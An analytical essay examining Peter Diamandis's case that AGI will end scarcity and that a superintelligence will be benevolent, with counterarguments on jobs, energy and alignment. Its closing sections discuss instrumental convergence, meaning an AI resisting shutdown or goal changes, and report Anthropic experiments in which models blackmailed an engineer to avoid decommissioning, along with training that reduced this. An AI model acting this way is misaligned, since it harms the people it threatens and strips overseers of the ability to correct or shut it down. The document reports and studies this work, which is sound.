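# Peter Diamandis's case that AGI and digital superintelligence will bring abundance

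## Who Diamandis is and what he claims about AI

Peter Diamandis is an American entrepreneur and author who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions for technical feats. He trained at MIT and Harvard Medical School, and for much of his career he has argued that technology can make necessities cheap enough for everyone. Since 2023 he has extended that argument to artificial intelligence. He expects machines to become far more intelligent than people and to be benevolent, and he thinks humanity may not survive in the long run without them.

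### Career and business interests

XPRIZE sets a goal and pays whoever reaches it. In one of its contests, teams must detect and extinguish a wildfire within ten minutes. Diamandis writes in *Metatrends*, his email newsletter, that the foundation has launched more than $600 million in competitions and that these have driven over $10 billion of research and development. He thinks about AI in the same way. When people ask him how anyone could cope with AI-made fakes, he tells them it is a great business opportunity and they should start a company.

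In 2008 he and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started Singularity University to teach executives and entrepreneurs about exponential technologies, those whose performance or price improves by a roughly constant factor in each period, as computing has. Diamandis draws on Kurzweil's forecasts in much of what he says about AI, especially the prediction that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In Singularity's *Unraveling the Future*, a podcast interview from the spring of 2023, Diamandis said that a single course had not been enough for the people who took it. So he created Abundance360, a year-round membership programme, and committed to running it for 25 years as a sort of countdown to the singularity, the point past which nobody can foresee what technology will bring. Its members meet at the Abundance Summit, an annual paid gathering of executives and investors.

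The word "abundance" comes from his 2012 book with the writer Steven Kotler, *Abundance: The Future Is Better Than You Think*. It means that energy, health care, education and most goods are cheap enough for everyone to have. According to Yusof in *Peter Diamandis on AI, abundance, and the future of humanity* (2026), the book's answer to the world's most pressing problems was accelerating technology and the rise of individual innovators. Diamandis and Kotler were less sure in private. Kotler recalled in a June episode of Moonshots (2025), Diamandis's podcast, that while writing the book they had asked each other whether the real choice was "abundance or bust". Diamandis's later claim that humanity may need a superintelligence to survive reflects some of that worry.

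Diamandis has a financial interest in optimism about AI. Besides the summit and the membership programme, he co-founded two venture capital firms, Link-Exponential Ventures and BOLD Capital Partners. The physicist Brian Keating, who interviewed him for Into the Impossible's *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating*, introduced him as a man who has funded AI labs. Diamandis's posts on AI also advertise his businesses. *Why AI Job Loss Is Actually Job Liberation* (2025) ends with an invitation to enrol in Abundance360, and *What you missed from the Abundance Summit* (2025) ends with a promotion for Fountain Life, a medical diagnostics company he co-founded and also advertised in the June 2025 podcast. Kotler said on Diamandis's own show that everybody he sees talking about AI on a stage makes a living from it.

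### The case in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Diamandis gives no strict test for it. On Moonshots he called it "a blurry line" and compared it to the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He said machines passed that test without anyone noticing. He usually calls AI far more capable than any human "digital superintelligence", while others call it artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

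Put together from his talks and posts, the case runs like this:

1. AI will soon pass human ability and will keep improving, in part by writing better versions of itself.
2. Intelligence on that scale, at almost no cost, will end most scarcity.
3. A superintelligence will probably be benevolent. It will be disposed to protect and help people, which is a different thing from being able to.
4. The lasting danger is that people will misuse AI in the years before then, while it is still a tool in their hands.
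5. Humanity is therefore safer with a superintelligence than without one.

Diamandis's conclusion depends heavily on AI being benevolent. If AI remains a tool however intelligent it becomes, each improvement also helps terrorists and hackers, and there is no obvious point at which more intelligence makes the world safer. Diamandis avoids this problem by claiming, as he did in June 2025, that AI will at some point stop being something people use and become something that can tell them to stop quibbling, because there is plenty to go around.

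Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend. Most AI safety researchers would put it at the centre of a case like Diamandis's, but he approaches it differently. Steven Parton, who hosted the Singularity interview, asked him whether AI "copilots", assistants that work alongside a professional, would keep AI aligned with human interests. Diamandis said they would in the short term. In the long term, he thought people would most likely merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces and give rise to a hybrid species. He compared the result to a body, saying that nobody stabs their own arm because it is part of them.

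### What he said from 2023 to the end of 2025

Much of the case was already in that interview. It took place soon after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had called for a six-month pause in AI development. Diamandis thought it naive to expect anyone to pause. He called AI "the most powerful technology that the human race is unleashing" and said it could solve humanity's challenges. He was describing AI in general, not AGI specifically, and a moment later he included quantum technologies in the description. He said only that AGI itself would be "a means" of creating abundance, picking up a remark by Elon Musk, who had answered Diamandis's talk of abundance for all with "most definitely after AGI".

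Diamandis said he had no reason to believe AI would turn against people, though he could well imagine people using it to do harm. The stronger claim that a superintelligence would be benevolent came up on 22 June 2023 in the Moonshots episode *AI Expert's Urgent Wake-Up Call*, with guest Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. The conversation also covered a more sober argument, that existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, is real but of unknown probability, while disruption caused by humans is certain.

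The theme of the March 2024 Abundance Summit was "The Great AI Debate". Diamandis has since recalled that a summit at about that time posed the questions of whether the human race can survive a digital superintelligence and whether it can survive without one. That same month he said he thinks wisdom grows with intelligence, "or, at least I hope so". In Moonshots' *Leading Experts Predictions on the Future of AI & AGI* (2024), released on 21 March, the hosts discussed clips of other people's forecasts, including Musk's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of global disaster. Salim Ismail, a regular partner of Diamandis on the show, argued there that more conscious beings do less harm, so the safe course is to make AI as conscious as possible.

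A year later a physics student asked Diamandis, in Moonshots' *Our Lives after the AI Revolution* (2025), why anyone would want to live a decade longer if robots will do the thinking and work around the clock. He answered that most people do jobs they never dreamed of to survive, and that the aim is to separate what they love doing from what they have to do. The summit email followed on 20 March 2025, with ten predictions about the coming decade, all from the summit's speakers. The AGI prediction came from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who expected AGI in two to three years and put the chance that "it's good" at 90 or 95 percent. Diamandis, who offered no probability of his own, restated this in his heading as a chance of more than 90 percent "of uplifting humanity".

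In October 2025, Diamandis wrote up a conversation with Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, in a post about job liberation. Hoffman had said that the net effect of the industrial revolution was more job creation in the long run. Above that quotation, Diamandis wrote that every technological revolution creates "exponentially more jobs than it destroys", though Hoffman did not say how many more. Diamandis often makes his case by passing on what others have told him, and his version can be stronger than the one he heard. Diamandis does acknowledge in the same post that job displacement is happening much faster than many people expected.

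Diamandis's fullest statement of the period is the June 2025 episode of Moonshots, a three-way debate with Gawdat and Kotler. The transcript is machine-generated and doesn't label the speakers, but they address one another by name often enough to tell them apart. All five claims come up in the debate, and Diamandis is more confident in some than in others.

### How firmly he holds each claim, and what 2026 changed

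Diamandis treats the arrival of superintelligence as settled. In the debate he said he had no doubt that people would build self-improving AI, and that it would be orders of magnitude smarter than the average human. He expected AGI within the next few years and did not think the exact date was worth arguing about. Two years earlier he had accepted a range from about 2025, Musk's guess, to 2029, Kurzweil's. This forecast is hard to test because it comes with no definition of AGI. Outsiders can check only the claim that AI keeps getting better.

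He is nearly as sure that AI will end scarcity, and his claims about this have grown stronger. In March 2026 he told Yusof that AI will solve "almost every problem we have", though he warned of a lot of turbulence on the way. In an interview that Into the Impossible released on 1 June 2026, he described *Solve Everything*, a paper he wrote with Alex Wissner-Gross, a regular on his podcast. *Solve Everything* forecasts that AI will solve mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and Diamandis said this would take five years. He then conceded that this "to some degree is belief" and that nobody can prove it. *We Are as Gods*, his new book with Kotler, keeps the 2012 thesis and says that events have confirmed it. It also lists problems that abundance itself causes, including obesity and depression, and its second half is about how to get through the coming age by changing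 one's mindset.

Diamandis is much less certain that AI will be benevolent, and he tends to run together the questions of whether it will be hostile, whether it will be wise, and whether it will look after people. He says flatly that he does not believe smarter AI will want to destroy humanity. He hedged about wisdom in March 2024, but by June 2025 he thought AI would "by definition" give people great wisdom, because it could simulate a billion scenarios and pick the best. A year later he made the same argument to Keating with no more doubt. But a system can predict the result of each choice and still not care about the people affected. Diamandis closed the 2025 debate by saying that he looked forward to a benevolent superintelligence stabilizing the world, and that this was "what I'm hoping for". Gawdat agreed with him, but Kotler, Diamandis's co-author, did not.

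He has no such doubts about misuse. In that debate, he said people with bad intentions were "our greatest fear" in the near term, and he expected them to act within two or three years. He did not mean rival governments, since he regards both the United States and China as rational actors with checks on what they do. He was also uneasy about the developers. He thought AI as it stood had "all the upside and very little downside", but the AI of the next two to five years concerned him a good deal. He complained that nobody was considering whether the next model might enable something massively dangerous, and he saw no action from the leaders of the free world. These concerns fit poorly with his reputation for untroubled optimism. The danger he describes is partly one of speed, and in 2026 he was still telling Yusof that technological acceleration has no "velocity knob".

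The boldest of the five claims is that humanity needs a superintelligence, and he seldom asserts it outright. He posed it as a question at the summit, and in June 2025 he raised it as an "idea" he wanted to return to, explaining that he worried about how turbulent the coming years would be.

Diamandis still held these views in 2026, though one remark seems at odds with them. He told Keating on Into the Impossible that humanity is "a transient boot disk for intelligence". A boot disk starts a computer and is then no longer needed. He said that biology gives rise to computers and then to AI, after which "we will then disappear, and the AI will persist". Yet in the same interview he said that people who hold godlike power have a responsibility to assure humanity's survival. The two statements are compatible if disappearing means merging into something else, which in 2023 he thought was the most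 likely future. He also told Keating that people will either couple with AI and go along with it or stay behind while it takes off. On that reading, a superintelligence would protect a successor to humanity as much as humanity itself.

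## Why he expects AI to end scarcity

Diamandis thinks scarcity usually reflects the limits of what people know how to do, and he likes to illustrate this with the history of energy. People once killed whales for lamp oil. Later they dug up mountainsides for coal and drilled for oil, and now they make electricity from sunlight, which reaches the Earth at several thousand times the rate at which humanity uses energy. The sunlight was always there, but people had no cheap way to collect it. He expects AI to make expertise plentiful in the same way, and then to do the same for nearly everything that expertise and labour produce.

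### How cheap intelligence would make goods cheap

A doctor's time is expensive because few people have the training and each has only so many hours. A program with the same skill has neither limit, since anyone with enough computers can run another copy. Diamandis calls this "intelligence as a service". He told Robb Report Singapore he would never have imagined that large language models would be free to billions of people.

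Robots would extend the process to physical work. In a February 2026 episode of Moonshots, transcribed in StationLM's *The AI CEO Arrives* (2026), the hosts said that Figure and Tesla planned to build millions, and eventually billions, of humanoid robots. China, the largest market, was then installing about a quarter of a million robots a year.

A country's output now depends on how many people work and how much each of them produces. If robots can do the work and also build more robots, output can grow without more workers until it reaches limits on energy, materials or land. Prices should fall too, because wages make up a large part of the cost of most goods, counting the wages of the people who mined the ore and built the factory. Without wages, the remaining cost is mostly energy and materials. In the June 2025 debate on Moonshots Podcast, Diamandis described the result as almost a post-capitalist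 society, in which "anything you want you can have" because AI designs it and robots and nanotechnology make it.

Prices fall this far only if companies compete. A firm with a patent or a monopoly can keep charging a high price no matter how little its product costs to make. Some things, such as land by the sea, would also stay scarce whatever machines can do. One of Diamandis's co-hosts expects handmade art to become far more valuable for this reason. Diamandis promises plenty in most goods, so this doesn't refute him, but people would still compete for the rest.

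### The targets in *Solve Everything*

Diamandis's most specific forecasts are in *Solve Everything: Achieving Abundance by 2035*, which runs to 92 pages and appeared online in February 2026. Wissner-Gross is the first author, and Diamandis gives him most of the credit for the ideas. A Daily Friend columnist called it deeply researched in *The Giddy Side of AI* (2026), but also described reading it with a scepticism that "started to glow hot".

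Wissner-Gross explained on the podcast that a field counts as "solved" once people can apply computing power to it and reliably get solutions, even if some of its questions remain unanswered. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Working out one protein's structure could take a doctoral student five years or more, and AlphaFold did it for millions of proteins almost overnight.

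To repeat that elsewhere, the authors want people to write "targeting systems," measures of success that are hard to cheat and have money attached, much like an XPRIZE. In Diamandis's health care example, a clinic that counts patients seen per hour will keep its visits short. Counting patients still healthy five years later would give it a reason to work differently.

Wissner-Gross listed the dates in his newsletter, in The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything*. The paper also opens with scenes from 2026, 2030 and 2035.

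| Years | Fields AI is to solve | Scene from the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | Mathematics, software and physics | A student designs a guidance system for clearing space debris in four hours, for the price of a pizza |
| 2028–2031 | Chemistry, materials science and biology | Patients subscribe to "Normal Liver Function" instead of buying pills |
| 2032–2035 | Energy, climate, food and infrastructure | Medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy with each year that passes |

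Fifteen "moonshots" accompany these dates. They include growing human organs on demand, doubling the healthy lifespan, giving every child a personal AI tutor, building commercial fusion plants, uploading a human mind and talking with animals. The energy target, according to a chapter summary by Ray Data Co, is a cost below two cents per kilowatt-hour, which covers generating the power over a plant's life but not delivering it to users.

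### A billion-fold of what?

Much of Diamandis's confidence comes from repeated doubling. He is right that twenty doublings give about a million-fold gain and thirty give about a billion-fold gain, but it is less clear what is doubling.

His favourite example is the digital camera. In the 2023 interview with Singularity University, he started from a camera of 0.01 megapixels and said that thirty doublings later it is "a billion fold better". A billionfold gain in resolution would give ten million megapixels, which no camera on sale has. A phone with 200 megapixels has 20,000 times the resolution of the early camera, which takes a little over fourteen doublings. Getting near a billion requires multiplying that gain by separate gains in price and weight. The resulting figure may be a fair measure of value for money, but it overstates how much the picture has improved.

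The same confusion affects AI, where a claim about doubling could refer to computing power, the price of an answer, or ability. One of the Moonshots hosts said in February 2026 that the cost of computing was dropping 90 percent a year. At that rate, it would fall a billion-fold in nine years, by 2035. This version of the claim is the most useful for an argument about scarcity because it concerns a price. Ability has no agreed unit, and a billion-fold drop in running costs would not make a system a billion times as capable.

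Diamandis has compared a billion-fold gap in intelligence to the gap between a hamster and a human, and in a 2024 post he based this on numbers of neurons. By published counts, a golden hamster has about 90 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, a ratio of roughly 950. The ratio is nearly the same for the cerebral cortex alone, with 17 million against 16 billion. That is about ten doublings, while a billion-fold gap requires about thirty. An animal with a billionth as many neurons as a human would have 86, fewer than the 302 in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

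The correction could even strengthen Diamandis's argument. If a physicist has a thousand times as many neurons as a hamster, ten doublings might be enough to put AI as far above people as the physicist is above the hamster. But this assumes that intelligence scales with the number of neurons, and African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people do.

The error doesn't undermine the economic argument, which requires only that AI be good enough and cheap enough to replace expert work. A machine as good as a competent doctor, at a thousandth of the price, would do more for most patients than a far better one that only a few hospitals could afford. The error does weaken the claim that enough intelligence will solve all remaining problems, because nobody knows how many problems a given number of doublings would solve.

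### Kotler's objection that AI is overhyped

Kotler told Diamandis in the June 2025 debate that AI was "massively overhyped". He used it every day and found that it fell short of what people claimed. He would polish a text with AI until he thought it gleamed, then meet his editor and find that they could not get past the second sentence. He said AI had improved the quality of people's work but lengthened their hours. He had also heard the same excitement about Bitcoin, blockchain and the metaverse, which made him more distrustful of people who make a living talking about AI. Kotler made an exception for coding. He called it a bounded problem, with a known start and finish, and thought computers would keep getting better at such problems.

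Diamandis left the reply to Gawdat, who granted that AI wrote badly but said that its direction was what mattered. Gawdat said that AI systems were starting to learn from data made by other AI systems and to prompt one another without people. He added that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that they could also run on far less computing. In February 2026, a listener asked Diamandis how AI could be close to AGI if people had to check everything it wrote. Diamandis replied that AI today is "the slowest and most incorrect it will ever be", and that AIs can check other AIs.

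Gawdat also mentioned AlphaFold, which is a better answer to Kotler. It does work that used to take skilled people years, and nothing comparable came out of the metaverse. But predicting a protein's shape is a bounded problem in Kotler's sense, so Kotler could say that he expected progress there. His "no like just no" was a response to talk of AGI being around the corner.

In February 2026, one of Diamandis's co-hosts gave a more mixed account from his own work. He sets about 250 AI agents to work on a problem at once. If he has set them up well, the problem comes back "perfectly solved". If the set-up is even slightly wrong, he gets a $2,000 bill and no usable result. Expertise of this kind is therefore cheap only for someone with enough expertise to describe the problem precisely.

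Kotler's trouble with his editor is harder to assess. It is evidence about mid-2025 models, and nobody can check a paragraph against a measurement the way a biologist can check a protein's predicted shape.

The schedule in *Solve Everything* sensibly starts with mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. The paper's opening scene describes proof as a utility priced in cents per theorem. Physics is due in the same two years, but a physics calculation with a definite answer is different from an open question about nature. In *What Peter Diamandis Meant When He Said AI Will Solve Everything*, a 21st Century Tech blogger asked five AI systems to explain the origin of the universe, antimatter and the cosmological constant, and thought none had an answer. Typing one question into a chatbot is a weak test, but physicists would still need telescopes to confirm even a brilliant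 theory of the Big Bang.

### What intelligence cannot speed up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point more generally in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take a certain amount of time however clever the experimenter is. In some fields the necessary data do not exist yet. Laws and habits also slow progress, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Amodei still expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Diamandis opened the 2025 debate with a similar forecast, Kurzweil's prediction of a century's progress between 2025 and 2035. The main difference is that Amodei starts counting only when powerful AI arrives.

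Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, three to find the molecule and seven to test it. An AI that finds the molecule in an afternoon cuts the total to seven years, and making the AI a billion times smarter barely shortens that. Developing drugs any faster requires changing how people test them.

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. *Nature Medicine* published the results of the drug's Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, in June 2025. Like any other drug, it still needed larger trials before regulators could approve it. Also in June, Diamandis was looking forward to "incredible breakthroughs" in physics, chemistry and biology within 12 to 24 months. Those breakthroughs may come, but patients would still wait years to benefit.

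Wissner-Gross and Diamandis expect a "Virtual Cell", a computer model of a living cell, to turn the human body into a software problem, which would move much of the testing onto computers. But scientists would need many real experiments to build the model and find its errors, and regulators would then have to trust it.

The two authors consider institutions the most serious obstacle. They call this obstacle "the Muddle", meaning bureaucracy and the habit of paying for hours worked instead of results. They also think there are only about 18 months in which to set the rules that will govern AI for decades. Even so, Ismail told them on the podcast that they were treating scarcity as a problem of technology, when regulation, incentives and existing power structures cause much of it. Wissner-Gross answered that people can either divide what exists differently or produce more, and should ask which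 is easier. That is a reasonable question about wealth in general, but it is less useful for problems such as a housing shortage, where local rules keep homes scarce by stopping people from building more.

Energy is a harder problem for the argument, because goods are supposed to become so cheap that they cost little more than their energy and materials, and AI needs a lot of both. In February 2026 the Moonshots hosts discussed a bill to halt new data centres in New York, which already had 130. They said the state's utilities had reported that electricity demand from data centres had tripled in a year, to 10 gigawatts.

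Diamandis suggested making data centres supply their own power and capping what households pay. Both ideas would protect consumers. But his predicted dates depend on building power plants quickly, and neither idea would do much to speed that up, because a large plant takes years to plan and build.

### Who receives the gains

However cheap goods become, people need some way to pay for them. Most now do so by working, and the step in the argument that makes goods cheap, producing them without workers, also removes the wages that would have bought them. (Job loss could also cause unrest, which belongs with the risks.)

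In the February 2026 episode, one of the hosts described two possible futures. In one, an employee sets up an AI that does the job several times better, stays at home and keeps the income. In the other, the company sets up the same AI and fires the employee. The technology is the same in both, so we can't tell from its power which to expect. Wissner-Gross suspected that neither would happen for the next few years, and that people who still had jobs would work harder.

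Elon Musk proposes a "universal high income", a payment to everyone large enough for a comfortable life. On Diamandis's podcast in January 2026, he went further and promised a universal "you can have whatever you want" income (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Musk told listeners not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted this advice with a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of American adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses. Those without savings would suffer most if the income came late or not at all.

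*Solve Everything* proposes free access to the services that AI has solved and a monthly allowance of computing for each person. According to Ray Data Co., it also lists gains that "pool at the top" among the ways its plan could fail. Ismail liked the goal but had no confidence that the public sector could reach it from today's taxes and welfare. Wissner-Gross replied that investors should fund basic infrastructure and executives should measure results instead of hours, but he did not say who would pay for the transition.

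Diamandis's best evidence on this point is the free chatbot. Companies have given billions of people access to a powerful technology without waiting for a government scheme, and even people with no savings benefit. But free access does not cover living expenses such as rent, and companies can start charging for it.

Gains as large as the authors expect should show up in GDP, which Wissner-Gross imagines doubling or tripling every year in the early 2030s.

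Yet Diamandis also considers GDP a bad measure, because it misses what people gain when things become cheap. He would replace it with an "Abundance Capability Index", which measures a country's capacity to solve problems. He is right that GDP barely counts free services. But economists do adjust GDP for falling prices, and it is awkward to forecast explosive GDP growth while rejecting GDP as a measure.

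Diamandis thinks AI has already begun to affect jobs. He described the job losses of early 2026 as "literally tasks being evaporated in front of our eyes". According to StationLM, Amazon had laid off 16,000 corporate employees and UPS had cut 30,000 jobs, partly because Amazon was delivering more of its own parcels. One of the hosts traced both sets of cuts to companies moving money from running costs, such as salaries, into AI data centres. If so, the companies cut jobs to pay for AI, and the cuts don't show that AI was already doing the work.

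## Why he expects superintelligence to be benevolent

An AI able to end scarcity could also do enormous harm, so Diamandis needs a reason to think a superintelligence would use its abilities to benefit people. He has drawn on six arguments. Three are his own, two come from Gawdat, and one is from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Even if they work, some of them show only that a superintelligence would have no motive to hurt anyone, which is not enough to make it benevolent.

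### Wisdom and foresight

Diamandis's simplest argument is that respect for life grows with intelligence. People are the most intelligent animals and the only ones that run wildlife hospitals. In a March 2024 episode of Moonshots, *Leading Experts Predictions on the Future of AI & AGI*, the hosts suggested that an AI a billion times smarter than people would treat people the way people treat their pets.

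But people do not treat most animals as pets. They kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and farming on that scale takes intelligence. Kotler offered another counterexample in the June 2025 debate on Moonshots Podcast, saying that Facebook already counts as a superintelligence and that such systems make things worse as much as they make them better. When Keating asked Diamandis on Into the Impossible whether enough bright students would produce more breakthroughs, Diamandis replied that they would also need the right mindset. Intelligence alone may not be enough for benevolence either.

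Diamandis puts more weight on foresight. He argues that an AI will be wise because it can simulate so many futures, and he compares it to village elders, who have watched many lives go well or badly. He told Keating that human psychology is not "that difficult to simulate", and that trillions of sensors would supply the data. Such forecasts would be valuable. Governments have often started wars they expected to win in weeks, and a reliable prediction might have stopped some of them.

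Keating objected that wisdom also takes judgment. Diamandis answered that wisdom means choosing among the possibilities. But a simulation doesn't make that choice. Suppose a forecast shows that a dam will flood the homes of 1,000 people and bring electricity to a million. Whether to build it depends on how much the 1,000 matter, and running the forecast another billion times won't settle that. A tyrant could use the same simulator to find the future in which he keeps power longest.

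Even a system that can identify the right answer may not act on it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave an example in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). If someone asks a chatbot whether to tell a person with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep or tell him he is the chosen one, it recommends sleep. But in real conversations with people who have such symptoms, chatbots have sometimes encouraged their delusions.

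### Gawdat's argument from efficiency

Gawdat wanted a firmer basis for expecting benevolence than the observation that very smart people are often kind. In the 2025 debate, he defined intelligence as bringing order to chaos, as a laser does with light that would otherwise scatter. He argued that greater intelligence achieves the same order with less waste, just as solar power wastes less than burning fuel, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would therefore avoid war, which is very wasteful. He imagined a commander ordering an AI to kill a million people. The AI would find the order stupid and settle the matter with the enemy's AI in a microsecond.

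He added that the benefits of intelligence dip at the level where people are clever enough to lead a country but not clever enough to talk to their enemies. He expects AI to pass through the same dip, and someone to use it to wage war at that stage. Diamandis had asked for this argument and raised no objection.

The part about war has support from political science. James Fearon showed in 1995 that because fighting harms both sides, there is usually a settlement both would prefer. Wars happen anyway, partly because each side hides its strength and neither can trust the other to keep a promise. AIs might be better at solving both problems. But the terms of a settlement depend on what each side could gain by fighting, and people facing a superintelligence would have little to bargain with.

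What counts as waste also depends on the goal. To someone who wants only timber, a forest left standing is wasted wood. Gawdat came close to conceding this a few minutes later, when he called intelligence "a force with no polarity" that could do good or kill everyone. He said that wisdom, by contrast, generally serves good ends, which leaves open how an AI would become wise.

### Plenty and the wish to dominate

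Diamandis thinks people pursue money and power because their brains evolved amid fear and scarcity. He argues that an AI would not share that history and, in a world of plenty, would have nothing to fight people for. He therefore finds it absurd when films show machines attacking people for their energy. Physics supports him on this point, since less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth and an AI could find far more energy in space than it could take from people.

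LeCun also argues that AI would lack a motive for conquest, a view Diamandis passed on in a December 2023 post. LeCun thinks the wish to dominate evolved in social species, whose members compete for rank, and does not come with intelligence itself. Orangutans, for example, are intelligent but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another. He sees no need for engineers to build such a drive into a machine.

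LeCun's view is reassuring about one danger, but it doesn't describe the superintelligence Diamandis wants. LeCun expects AI to remain under human control, while Diamandis hopes for an AI that will stabilize the world and tell people to stop quibbling, presumably including leaders who would rather continue. An AI with no wish to be in charge would do that only if someone told it to, and the outcome would then depend on who gave the order.

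### Learning values from people

Gawdat also argues that AI systems learn values from people, as children do. In his book *Scary Smart* (2021), he compared AI to the infant Superman, who grew up to protect people because the couple who adopted him taught him to. With worse parents, he could have become a villain. In the clips that Diamandis played in March 2024, Musk similarly said that people should raise AI like a child and teach it to be truthful.

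In the 2025 debate, Gawdat said that AIs may learn ethics from people who show it to them, just as they have learned everything else. But he thought people were setting a poor example. He said the four biggest uses of AI investment are killing (autonomous weapons), gambling (financial trading), spying (surveillance) and selling (advertising).

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence itself produces benevolence. If it does, a badly raised AI will become kind once it is smart enough, whereas if upbringing matters, a superintelligence will be benevolent only if people raise it well. LeCun's argument raises a similar difficulty, because if intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, there is no obvious reason why it should bring a wish to protect.

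Gawdat could answer that an AI's upbringing shapes its behavior in the valley and its intelligence does so later. A badly raised AI would then do harm for some years and grow out of it. But this assumes the AI would let its values change, and there is a well-known argument that it would not.

### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made that argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. Suppose the robot has no fear or ambition, only the goal of winning as many games as it can. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to get more. And if someone changed its goal to winning at draughts, it would win fewer games of chess, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist the change.

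The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he defended two claims:

- **The orthogonality thesis:** more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.
- **Instrumental convergence:** a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged, improving its own abilities and acquiring resources.

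LeCun could accept the first claim, which is close to his own. The second counters his view by explaining how a machine could seek power without any inborn wish for it. It also weakens the argument from plenty, because a robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible could always use more computers, and the nearest materials for making them are on Earth.

Soares's recent version adds a reason to expect AI to have the wrong goals. Developers adjust an enormous network until it performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and he compares this to growing an organism. Evolution gave early humans a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to eat well when such foods were scarce. Once people could make whatever food they liked, the same taste led them to eat Oreos. An AI could similarly learn drives that make it helpful in training but lead it to behave differently when it has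 more options. He told Clearer Thinking that such an AI would kill people as a side effect, much as builders kill ants when they put up a skyscraper.

Space holds so much energy that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing the Earth, so even a slight concern for people might save them. Soares doubts this, and his reason also applies to the comparison with pets. People had some liking for wolves, he said, and bred them into dogs. An AI with a slight liking for people might likewise turn them into something it preferred.

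Instrumental convergence means an AI would have reasons to do things such as resist being switched off, but it could have stronger reasons not to. If a robot's main goal is to do what its owner wants, it should let the owner switch it off. The danger Omohundro describes arises when an AI pursues some other goal without limit, so the risk depends largely on whether developers can avoid building such an AI.

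### Moral truth and human writing

Some philosophers think that intelligence and morality are less independent than Bostrom's thesis suggests. Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If so, a superintelligence might discover moral truths the way it discovers mathematical ones, and seeing that cruelty is wrong might give it a reason to avoid cruelty. This argument would be the best support for Diamandis's claim about wisdom, though he does not make it.

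Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a related point in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argued that the case that AI is dangerous uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that presumably includes the ability to reflect on its goals. But it would keep a foolish goal forever only if its intelligence were just skill at achieving whatever goals it already has.

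Bostrom had anticipated some of this. He used "intelligence" to mean skill in prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and he argued that a system could be highly intelligent without caring about morality, even if moral truths exist. People often know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Moral truth might also be worse for humanity than Diamandis hopes. If the right thing to do were to create as much happiness as possible, a superintelligence might conclude that other beings could make better use of the Earth.

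A more practical reply is that Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, while developers build a much narrower range. Today's language models first learn to predict a huge amount of human writing, so they pick up human ideas of kindness and fairness along with everything else. Soares accepts that current models are mostly helpful but thinks this proves little, because a model with good values and a model with strange ones would both behave well in ordinary use. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that make the two behave differently.

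### The blackmail experiments

In May 2025, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 often turned to blackmail in a fictional test when it believed engineers were about to shut it down. Anthropic then ran a larger study on models from several companies. In one scenario, an AI with the goal of serving American interests works for a company. It learns from company emails that an employee named Kyle is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair.

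Many models threatened to expose him. Opus 4 had the highest rate, 96 percent, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. One model wrote that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it would no longer be able to serve its goal. Omohundro had predicted the same reasoning for his chess robot.

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Anthropic had taught these models good behaviour almost entirely through chat and had given them little practice at acting on their own. In an unfamiliar situation, they fell back on what they had learned from the text they were first trained on, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story would. Anthropic was blunter on X, where it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

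To test the explanation, the researchers trained models on new stories in which AIs behaved well, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these stories, along with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. This shows that good stories help, but it is weaker evidence that bad stories caused the problem, because the training could have worked even if the blackmail had another cause.

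Other results cast doubt on Soares's complaint that developers can only hide bad drives. When the researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of AIs refusing to misbehave in situations much like the tests, its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The team then got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the AI advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. Training on this advice changed the model's behaviour in a very different situation, which is hard to explain if training only covers up bad behaviour.

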